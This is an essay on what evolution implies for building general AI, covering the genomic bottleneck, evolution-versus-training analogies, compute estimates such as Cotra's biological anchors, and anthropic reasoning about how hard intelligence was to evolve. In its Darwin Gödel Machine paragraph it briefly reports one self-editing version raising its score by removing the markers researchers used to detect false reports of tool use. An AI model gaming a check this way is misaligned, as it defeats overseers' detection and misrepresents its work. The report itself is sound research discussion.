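Natural selection adds information slowly. In a simple population without sex, if half of each generation fails to reproduce, selection adds at most about one bit per generation, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice. Keeping only the best individual in a thousand would add about ten bits. The human line has had roughly 240,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee line, so at one bit per generation it would have gained about 30 kilobytes. Sexual reproduction can raise the rate considerably because it lets selection sort many genes at once.

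A language model can store far more. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version of the model Llama 3 kept about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training. That comes to about a trillion bits. This figure measures the model's storage space, so the useful content may be smaller.

*Lost in translation* estimates that the human genome can hold only about 6 billion bits, roughly as much as a compact disc. It gives 10¹⁴ bits as a conservative estimate for the brain's synapses, assuming just one bit for each. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the information in the genome at about 10⁹ bits and in the wiring of the human cortex at no less than 10¹⁵. The exact gap is uncertain, but on any of these figures the genome is thousands of times too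 small to list the brain's connections. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, far more than the roughly 9 × 10⁴ needed for a full table of possible connections among its 302 neurons.

The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls the compression of a brain's wiring into such rules the genomic bottleneck, and argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than learned. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a pup raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Learning helps when the surroundings change quickly, but an animal that can already do most things at birth is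 more likely to survive its first month.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can specify a capable network. They gave each unit in a network a binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on the task and training the small one to reproduce the large network's connections.

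In a test on handwritten digits, a small network with about 2,000 parameters generated the roughly 600,000 parameters of a larger one. The larger network recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent after ordinary training. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network generated with 92-fold compression classified 76 per cent correctly before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

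The compressed networks started out performing better but did not learn any faster afterwards. Rules learned from digits slowed learning on pictures of clothes, though rules for the early layers of a network trained on photographs helped with house numbers. So the experiment explains how a genome might pass on a skill better than how it might pass on a talent for learning. For efficiency, Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the "evolution" and the "learning", so they showed that a good compressed solution exists, but not that mutation and selection would find it.

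### Which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution

The genome's small size weakens the most obvious comparison, which likens training to evolution and the trained network to the brain. Training directly sets billions of weights, which encode, among other things, facts about history and chemistry. Natural selection could not have stored anything similar in a genome.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) instead compares the genome to the training code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself, and an adult's thinking to running the trained system. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of natural selection.

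Karpathy's view falls between these. He says that animals depend heavily on what evolution built in, as when a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth. He does not know how to rerun evolution, but he says that imitating documents from the internet also produces a starting point with much knowledge and intelligence built in. He therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He thinks later training, such as reinforcement learning, can build on this starting point.

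| In people | Training as evolution | Genome as code | Pretraining as evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers | Pretraining |
| Genome | Trained weights | Training code | Pretrained weights |
| Learning during life | What the model works out while it runs | Training | Learning from prompts and later training |

Patel objects that evolution supplies a method for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answers that pretraining does both. As a network learns to continue text, it picks up facts and forms internal circuits for tasks such as learning from examples in its prompt. He thinks the facts may hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

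Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution is more than a figure of speech, because gradient descent produced in-context learning, a second way of learning that no programmer wrote. He also mentions research in which networks trained to fit straight lines to points in a prompt showed signs of internally running something like gradient descent. But unlike evolution, pretraining starts with the products of existing minds and copies them.

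The choice of mapping changes what human evolution is evidence for. If training corresponds to evolution, the human case suggests that a long enough training run might produce a general intelligence directly. If the genome corresponds to code, the human case suggests that a good learning algorithm exists and has a short description, at most 750 megabytes including the instructions for the rest of the body. That is encouraging for programmers, but they would still have to work out how to write the algorithm, and a genome produces a brain only with the help of a living cell and a body around it.

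### Byrnes's case against rerunning the search

Byrnes rejects the evolutionary picture of AI development only if it has three features together:

- An automatic outer process searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer process does most of the design, and people don't understand how the result works.
- The inner algorithm is the general intelligence by itself, and can go on learning without help from the outer process.

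He is willing to predict a future with any two of these. For example, engineers might use automatic search to set a few adjustable numbers in a learning algorithm they designed. Or they might run an intelligent system that never stops training, just as a person never stops learning. Both differ from natural selection, which designed the brain from scratch and plays no part when a person answers a question.

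His first reason is that engineers usually copy nature's results without repeating the evolutionary search that produced them. The Wright brothers studied the natural example, worked out principles and tested their own designs, as do people who build robots or try to imitate photosynthesis.

He also argues that automatic search works well when each candidate takes little computation to run and the solution is too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, runs in a fraction of a second and has to contain a great deal of detail about what things look like. Search suits learning algorithms much less well, because their principles may be simple and testing one properly can take weeks on a large computer. If every candidate needed months to grow into a general intelligence, engineers would get only a few dozen results, too few for a blind search to invent anything. They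 would do better to study each failure and fix it.

These are good reasons to expect a blind search from scratch to lose to human designers, but they don't show that such a search would fail with more time. Byrnes also acknowledged a weak point in his argument, which is that a single outer process might produce an inner algorithm that already knows a great deal and can keep learning. He doubted this, partly because a system that already knows the answers is under less pressure to learn how to find them. He recognised that GPT-3 already did some of what he described, but thought its limited prompt would prevent it from learning indefinitely.

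### Pope on wasted learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) criticises the forecast that AI systems' abilities will rise suddenly during training. Some people expect this because human abilities rose sharply within a tiny part of evolutionary time.

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on some of the learning that would otherwise have died with them. A brain that makes two small updates per second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, and selection makes only one slight change to the genes per generation. Pope calculates that if culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

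With a fixed budget, AI developers generally get more ability by training one large model than by training millions of small ones with different designs. So they don't train a system for billions of steps, delete it, and start again with one small change to its design. Because AI training doesn't discard learning on a comparable scale, AI systems have no comparable gain to make by starting to keep it. Pope accepts that AI abilities could still rise quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems helping with AI research.

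He also says that if the cause of the human jump is absent from AI development, nobody should use evolution to forecast how fast AI will advance. That seems right for forecasts of sudden jumps. It does little to weaken the claim that engineers can reach human-level generality, and in one way it supports that claim, because evolution produced people even though it discarded nearly everything that individual organisms learned. His figures are rough, since nobody knows how to compare an update in a brain with a change in a gene pool.

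### Can automatic searches design learners?

In 2021 Byrnes said that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that automatic searches for new ones had not produced leading results. Two years later, *Complex computation from developmental priors* still described evolutionary search as unable to discover powerful network designs systematically.

The clearest counterexample so far is a 2025 *Nature* paper by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They replaced the usual hand-written rule for reinforcement learning with a neural network. The network took in a record of an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and determined how the agent's behaviour and predictions changed. Some of those predictions had no preset meaning, so the network could use them for whatever proved useful. An outer process adjusted the network so that a population of agents, learning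 in many environments, earned more reward. The resulting rule beat the leading human-designed rules on 57 Atari games and also did well in environments not used in the search.

Byrnes's generalisation about who invents learning algorithms therefore no longer holds, but his explanation for it has held up better. He expected automatic search to work where each run takes little enough compute to repeat very many times, as it does for agents learning Atari games. People also designed the agents and the form of the learning rule. The outer process used gradients, so the result is evidence for automatic design but not for blind mutation.

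AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, looks more like evolution. It keeps a population of computer programs, uses a language model to modify the better ones, and runs and scores the new programs automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, and sped up a calculation used to train its own language model.

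The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in the same year, applies a similar idea to a program that writes software. The program edits its own code, and an archive keeps many of the resulting versions, including some weaker ones that may later lead to better ones. Its success rate at fixing a set of real software faults rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But the search changed only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself. In a separate test meant to stop false reports of tool use, one version raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such reports.

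In both systems, the language model has learned what sensible code looks like, so its changes are far more likely to help than random ones. This makes it more like Turing's experimenter, who can think of a remedy for a fault, than like mutation.

Blind variation has also made a return. Xin Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that evolution strategies could adjust every parameter of language models that had up to several billion parameters. The method used only about 30 variants per step and did better than standard reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. By the (d + 1)/n formula, 30 variants should give an almost useless estimate of the gradient. A likely explanation is that pretraining leaves relatively few directions that matter for a new task, so most of the error is harmless. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues later made the method much faster for large populations by using mutations with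 a simpler structure, and used it to train a small language model from scratch.

In 2026, Immanuel Abdi and colleagues found that models trained with evolution strategies lost more of their earlier abilities than models trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Evolution strategies came close to the standard method on mathematics and reasoning tests for a similar amount of computation, but their updates were much larger and changed far more of the parameters. Random changes that do not affect performance on the new task may greatly affect performance on an old one.

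These methods need little compute partly because most of the learning has already happened through gradient descent. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine get their mutations from pretrained models, and Qiu and colleagues began with networks that could already read and calculate. A search that had to produce a general learner from scratch would have no pretrained models to build on and would have to train every candidate in full.

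## How much computation evolution used and engineers need

Whether it is feasible to search for a general learner from scratch depends on how much computation the search would take. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run all the nervous systems that natural selection has tested. They give their result in operations per second (FLOPS), while other writers give the total number of operations (FLOP). A computer that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

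### Counting the world's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals, because scoring a candidate for intelligence probably means simulating its brain. Their sum goes as follows:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time.
2. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons. A honeybee has nearly ten times as many, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so it is generous to give every insect a fruit fly's brain. That makes 10²⁴ insect neurons.
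3. Birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵.
4. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run 10⁹ times faster than life.

Humans barely affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, so together they had less than a ten-millionth of all the neurons in the sum.

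The computer therefore needs a speed of 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c, or 10³⁴ × c, FLOPS, where c is the number of FLOPS it takes to simulate one neuron in real time. c depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to rerun evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
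| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. A figure of 10³¹ would mean that a neuron needs only one operation every thousand seconds. They may have counted the computation saved by using abstract models twice.

The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, power would increase tenfold about fifteen times in a century, and the K computer's successor would run at about 10³¹ FLOPS. The printed lower end would then be just about within reach, contrary to their conclusion. With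 10³⁴, the successor would still be a thousand times too slow, and their conclusion holds.

### Work an engineer could skip

Much of the computation in this sum didn't help produce intelligence. Immune systems and parasites have always evolved against each other, for example, and selection for resistance to disease doesn't make an animal cleverer. Some mutations keep recurring even though they killed every organism that had them before. Natural selection also can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, whereas a search guided by a language model, like AlphaEvolve, can. And a lineage can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. An engineer could accept a temporarily worse design, or set a series of gradually harder tests that lead to a better one.

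Shulman and Bostrom expect such improvements to save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but say that the number is unknown and could be 5, 10 or 25. Saving 5 orders of magnitude from the top of the range leaves 10³⁹ FLOPS, far beyond any computer, while saving 25 from the corrected bottom leaves 10⁹, which a cheap phone exceeds.

The kinds of waste in evolution are easy to list but hard to measure. If 99 in 100 mutations are useless, an engineer who avoids all the useless ones saves only two orders of magnitude. Savings from different sources multiply, but saving 25 orders of magnitude would take about a dozen independent savings of that size. This is some reason to doubt the most optimistic figure, though a search that worked on different principles might not be limited to removing waste.

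### The cost of a world to live in

The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. A brain helps an animal survive by controlling its body in its surroundings, so a computer would have to simulate both if intelligence could evolve only in a realistic world. If simulating that world took a thousand operations for every one used to simulate neurons, the whole range would rise by three orders of magnitude. Robots would not need the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom think they might take millions of years to repeat the important steps.

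They think it more likely that engineers would do better with an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving. A good test might then need far fewer operations than simulating a brain for an animal's whole life, so the environment could reduce the computation needed instead of adding to it. Today's evidence for this comes mainly from systems that learn games or write programs, where the test takes little computation because the task is narrow. Nobody knows how little computation a test of general intelligence could take.

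### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

The brain's own computation is easier to estimate than evolution's, because researchers can study a living brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- add up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what it does;
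- take a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole;
- use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to work out the most it could compute;
- use the rate at which its parts exchange information as a guide.

In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to match the brain at its tasks. His range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, according to the blogger Scott Alexander. These figures are lower than those for the more detailed brain emulations, because a machine can match a brain at a task without reproducing how its neurons work.

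An H100, a chip widely used in AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOPS. If Carlsmith is right, one chip has the raw computing power of a brain. But it still needs the right program, and finding that program may take vastly more computation than running it.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to find it. In a 2020 report she forecast when developers would be able to train "transformative AI", AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, she took the brain as proof that the computation used to "train" it is enough to train a general intelligence. There is no single way to measure that computation, so she used six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

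Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while a person grows up, which she took to last 32 years. Three other anchors start from an artificial network about as powerful as the brain and differ in how long the network must act before its performance can be judged. The last anchor bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

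The basic calculation for the lifetime anchor multiplies 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, by 10¹⁵ FLOPS to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's central estimate was higher, about 10²⁸ FLOP, because the things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave this anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

Comparing Cotra's evolution anchor with Shulman and Bostrom's result requires multiplying their speeds by the number of seconds in a year. The corrected range is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total, and Cotra's figure lies just below it. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPS, divided among 86 billion neurons, is about 12,000 FLOPS per neuron. If all 10²⁵ neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count needed that much for a billion years, the total would be about 4 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, roughly 40,000 times Cotra's figure. That is probably too high, because their count was generous and an insect's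 neurons have fewer connections than a person's. But it shows how far apart reasonable estimates can be even before anyone adjusts for waste or the environment.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. Its calculation relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information and so limits how much computation a given supply of energy can power. The old figure is less than six times the new one, a small difference given that the computation needed to simulate a neuron is by itself uncertain by a factor of 10¹⁰.

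### What developers use now

Developers of large AI models often keep their methods secret, so outsiders have to estimate how much computation they used. If they know the size of a language model and the amount of text, they can use this rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights, or about six in total. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure. For other models, Epoch AI multiplies the computing power of the chips by the length of the training run, or infers the computation from benchmark scores. When its researchers checked the benchmark method on models whose computation they knew, the estimates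 were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

These methods put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first model above 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and in September 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. Some newer models probably used more. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and informal estimates for the largest models of 2026 exceed 10²⁷. If these figures were a few times higher or lower, the comparison with evolution would change little.

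| Process | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One brain for 32 years, at 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 10²⁴ |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does by age 32. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's computation, that multiple could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000. But the training used only a twentieth of the computation in Cotra's lifetime anchor, which allows for inefficient technology.

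Cotra's evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computation that went into Grok 4. One of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is about as powerful as 700,000 H100 chips. At full speed, it would need about 4.5 trillion years to perform that much computation, more than 300 times the age of the universe.

Engineers can't expect to match evolution's computation by spending more, so they need a method that takes much less computation. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP about twenty years after Grok 4, but much of the growth has come from spending more money. Even if chips delivered twice as much computation per dollar every two years, a training run would by then cost 200 billion times what it does today.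 For a run that now costs $100 million, that is $20 quintillion, well over 100,000 times the annual output of the world economy.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky argues that no one can use biological totals to work out how much computation such a method would need. He begins with Moravec's 1988 estimate, based on the workings of the retina, that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

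Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about intelligence, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. Available computing power has followed a steady trend. Knowledge about intelligence is hard to measure, and he says "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power a given level of knowledge would require. Even a perfect forecast of available computing power would therefore be useless for predicting the date, because we wouldn't know how much was needed.

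He is nevertheless sure that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind that needs fewer operations than the brain. One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can do the jobs of a thousand slow ones in turn, but the slow ones can't always replace it, because some steps need the results of others. Neurons are also imprecise, and it would take many of them to add two five-digit numbers exactly, which a computer does in one operation.

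Both points suggest some mental tasks would take far fewer operations on a computer than in a brain, though they do not show how many fewer. Yudkowsky also says the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. This is weaker support because a brain could waste energy on every signal and still use no more signals than it needs.

Grok 4's history suggests that method matters a great deal, even among similar systems. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third as much as Grok 4, though it calls this figure speculative. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that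 other companies had made. Two animals with the same number of neurons can differ in ability for similar reasons.

### A ceiling, but a high one

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the weaknesses that critics find in Cotra's method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set limits on a forecast. On this view, the evolution anchor need not resemble what engineers will do. If one method is known to produce intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, the most efficient method can't need more.

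The 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate is a true ceiling only if it covers everything that evolution's success depended on. It leaves out the environment, and if life had to begin on many planets before intelligence appeared on one, the computation on all of them would count too. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. Cotra gave a 10 per cent probability to all six of her anchors being far too low. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the evolution anchor to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100, which would lower the ceiling but still leave it well out of reach.

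Even Yudkowsky uses both of Cotra's extremes as a rough guide. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky says that Moravec's mistake was to leave out the computation needed for training, which lies somewhere between the amount used in a human childhood and the amount used in the whole of evolution. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that range spans about seventeen orders of magnitude. Most of Cotra's forecast came from the anchors inside it, which depend on how artificial networks learn as well as on biology.

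Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and almost an 80 per cent chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022). A retrospective on Alexander's blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), credits her report with predicting the current AI boom but says that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It says that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If Cotra's later dates prove too late, Karnofsky can say that they were only ever limits, but people who planned around the 50 per cent date will have been misled.

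### What present systems imply

If present AI systems count as general, as Chen and colleagues believe, a single training run of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to produce human-level generality. That upper bound on the computation needed is about a hundred trillion times lower than Cotra's evolution anchor.

That comparison favours the developers, because evolution's total includes every failed design, while the developers' total covers only the final run. Developers also train many smaller models to find out which methods work. But even if those experiments took a thousand times as much computation as the final run, the total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, 10¹¹ times less than evolution's.

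Producing the training text also took computation, because people had to think before they could write it. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each had used 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too high because so many died young, all human thought would total about 10³⁵ FLOP. Adding all of this to the computation used to train a language model would still give only a millionth of the evolution anchor. However, evolution had already produced the brains that did this thinking. A successful language model would therefore show how little computation engineers need to make a general intelligence in a world that already contains one. The evolution anchor would remain the only estimate for making one without any help from existing minds.

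If present systems are not general, 10²⁷ FLOP is not an upper limit on the computation engineers need. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it had tried on its own work tasks, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. Nor would 10²⁷ FLOP be a minimum, because a better method than those that failed might succeed with less, as a growing child does with about 10²⁴ FLOP and a brain that evolution has already designed. Developers could not tell from these totals whether they needed ten times more computation or a different kind of machine.

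## Whether the evolution of human intelligence was a rare accident

Estimates of how much computation evolution used cover only Earth, where evolution produced intelligent life. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligent life, evolution needed extraordinary luck to do so here. Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve, and that assumption would then be false.

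Shulman and Bostrom explain why the existence of people doesn't prove this premise. In one scenario, human-level intelligence is not hard to evolve, and most planets with life produce it. In another, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both scenarios, all evolved intelligent beings will find that evolution produced them, because there is nobody to ask the question on planets where it didn't. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes produce observers.

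In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) illustrates such effects with a barn that is losing wheat. The farmer thinks mice and rats are equally likely culprits. He sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for a rat, he learns almost nothing from the catch, since he would probably have caught a mouse even if rats were taking most of the wheat.

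This problem does not affect traits that observers don't need. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses the example of sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so its existence is good evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning does not work for intelligence, because observers need it.

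### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows this but can see only their own room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

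The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells her to reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class. The reference class is the set of observers she might have turned out to be, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before she learns her room number, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. Afterwards she should favour heads, because everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails:

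P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a rule that people can add to SSA, one's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, so she should begin by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

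| Probability of heads | Before she learns her room number | After |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) implies that human existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, because every member of the class finds that evolution produced it. But SSA does not specify the reference class, and a different one can change the answer. If the class included every animal with experiences, beings as intelligent as people would make up a larger share of it in a universe where intelligence evolved easily, so human existence would be some evidence that it did.

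SIA overwhelmingly favours easy evolution. If intelligence evolves on most living planets, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario. Under SIA, someone who began by thinking the two scenarios equally likely should therefore consider the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. Even if biologists then found evidence that favoured the hard scenario by a factor of a trillion trillion (10²⁴), the easy one would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ times as probable.

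### Why some people distrust SIA

Shulman offers an example that makes SIA look sensible. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random telephone number if heads and a hundred if tails. A listener whose phone rings should clearly bet on tails. Defenders of SIA think that existing is the same kind of evidence as getting the call. Critics can reply that the cases differ because a listener who gets no call can observe that fact, while someone who never exists can't observe anything.

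Shulman also mentions collective betting as a motive for accepting SIA. If everyone in the coin-toss example bets a pound on tails, at even odds, before learning their room number, the group loses £10 when the coin lands heads and wins £1,000 when it lands tails. Betting as SIA recommends is therefore good for the group. But this may show only that people should bet this way when they care about the group's winnings, not that tails is more probable.

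Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA may seem objectionable because it leads to strong conclusions about the world with almost no observation. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it does. SIA can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, because simulated people might vastly outnumber others.

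But SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared soon after life did, few civilisations would find that they had evolved as late as humans did, about 4.5 billion years after their planet formed. And if intelligent life were very common, some of it might have colonised Earth before humans could evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not as extremely rare as in the hard scenario.

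Anyone who accepts SIA therefore has a strong reason to believe that intelligence was not hard to evolve. People who reject SIA can still believe this, but they need evidence undistorted by the selection effect. They can look for such evidence in animals and fossils.

### What convergent evolution can rule out

Any beings who ask whether their intelligence was a rare accident must have ancestors in which everything intelligence requires evolved at least once. This selection effect does not guarantee that any of these things evolved twice, or in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which different lineages separately evolve a similar trait, is therefore evidence that the trait was not extremely hard to evolve.

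Crows and octopuses each evolved intelligence separately from humans. Shulman and Bostrom date the wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses to at least 560 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from the human lineage about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence.

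These animals make it less likely that intelligence was hard to evolve, because they rule out some of the possible barriers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it was hard, divided equally among five possible barriers: the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, brains as clever as a crow's, and the step from there to people. Ruling out the crow's brain as a barrier leaves 40 per cent for hard and 50 per cent for easy. The chance that intelligence was hard to evolve then falls only to 40/90, or about 44 per cent, because the other four barriers remain possible.

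Crows, octopuses and people may also have inherited a lucky trait from their common ancestor that made their intelligence possible. That ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, yet all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor of those lineages already had. Some obscure feature of early nerve cells might have made later intelligence possible in the same way, and that feature might have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. All these animals also evolved on Earth, so comparing them can't show whether Earth itself is unusually favourable to intelligence.

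Convergence also does not show that evolution can easily get from a crow's intelligence to a person's. A crow's brain may work in a way that natural selection could not have extended to human level. No other lineage is known to have reached that level, except perhaps Neanderthals, who shared almost all of their evolutionary history with modern humans.

The lack of a second lineage is weak evidence that this last step was hard. Humans fill the niche of dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction. They also began asking whether their intelligence was a rare accident very soon, in geological terms, after they became able to ask. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

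### Carter's argument from timing

The date at which intelligence appeared is also evidence. Carter compared the time that evolution on Earth had taken, about 4 billion years, with the total time for which the Sun would support life, which he took to be about 10 billion years. He argued as follows:

1. Nobody can calculate how long intelligence usually takes to evolve on a planet like Earth.
2. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and gravity, which have nothing directly to do with the pace of evolution. It would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts, so the usual time is probably either much shorter or much longer.
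3. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared early in Earth's history, but it did not.
4. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence. The rare planets that did would have beaten the odds, but few would have beaten them by more than necessary, so intelligence would tend to appear late in a planet's habitable life.
5. Therefore, the usual time is probably much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

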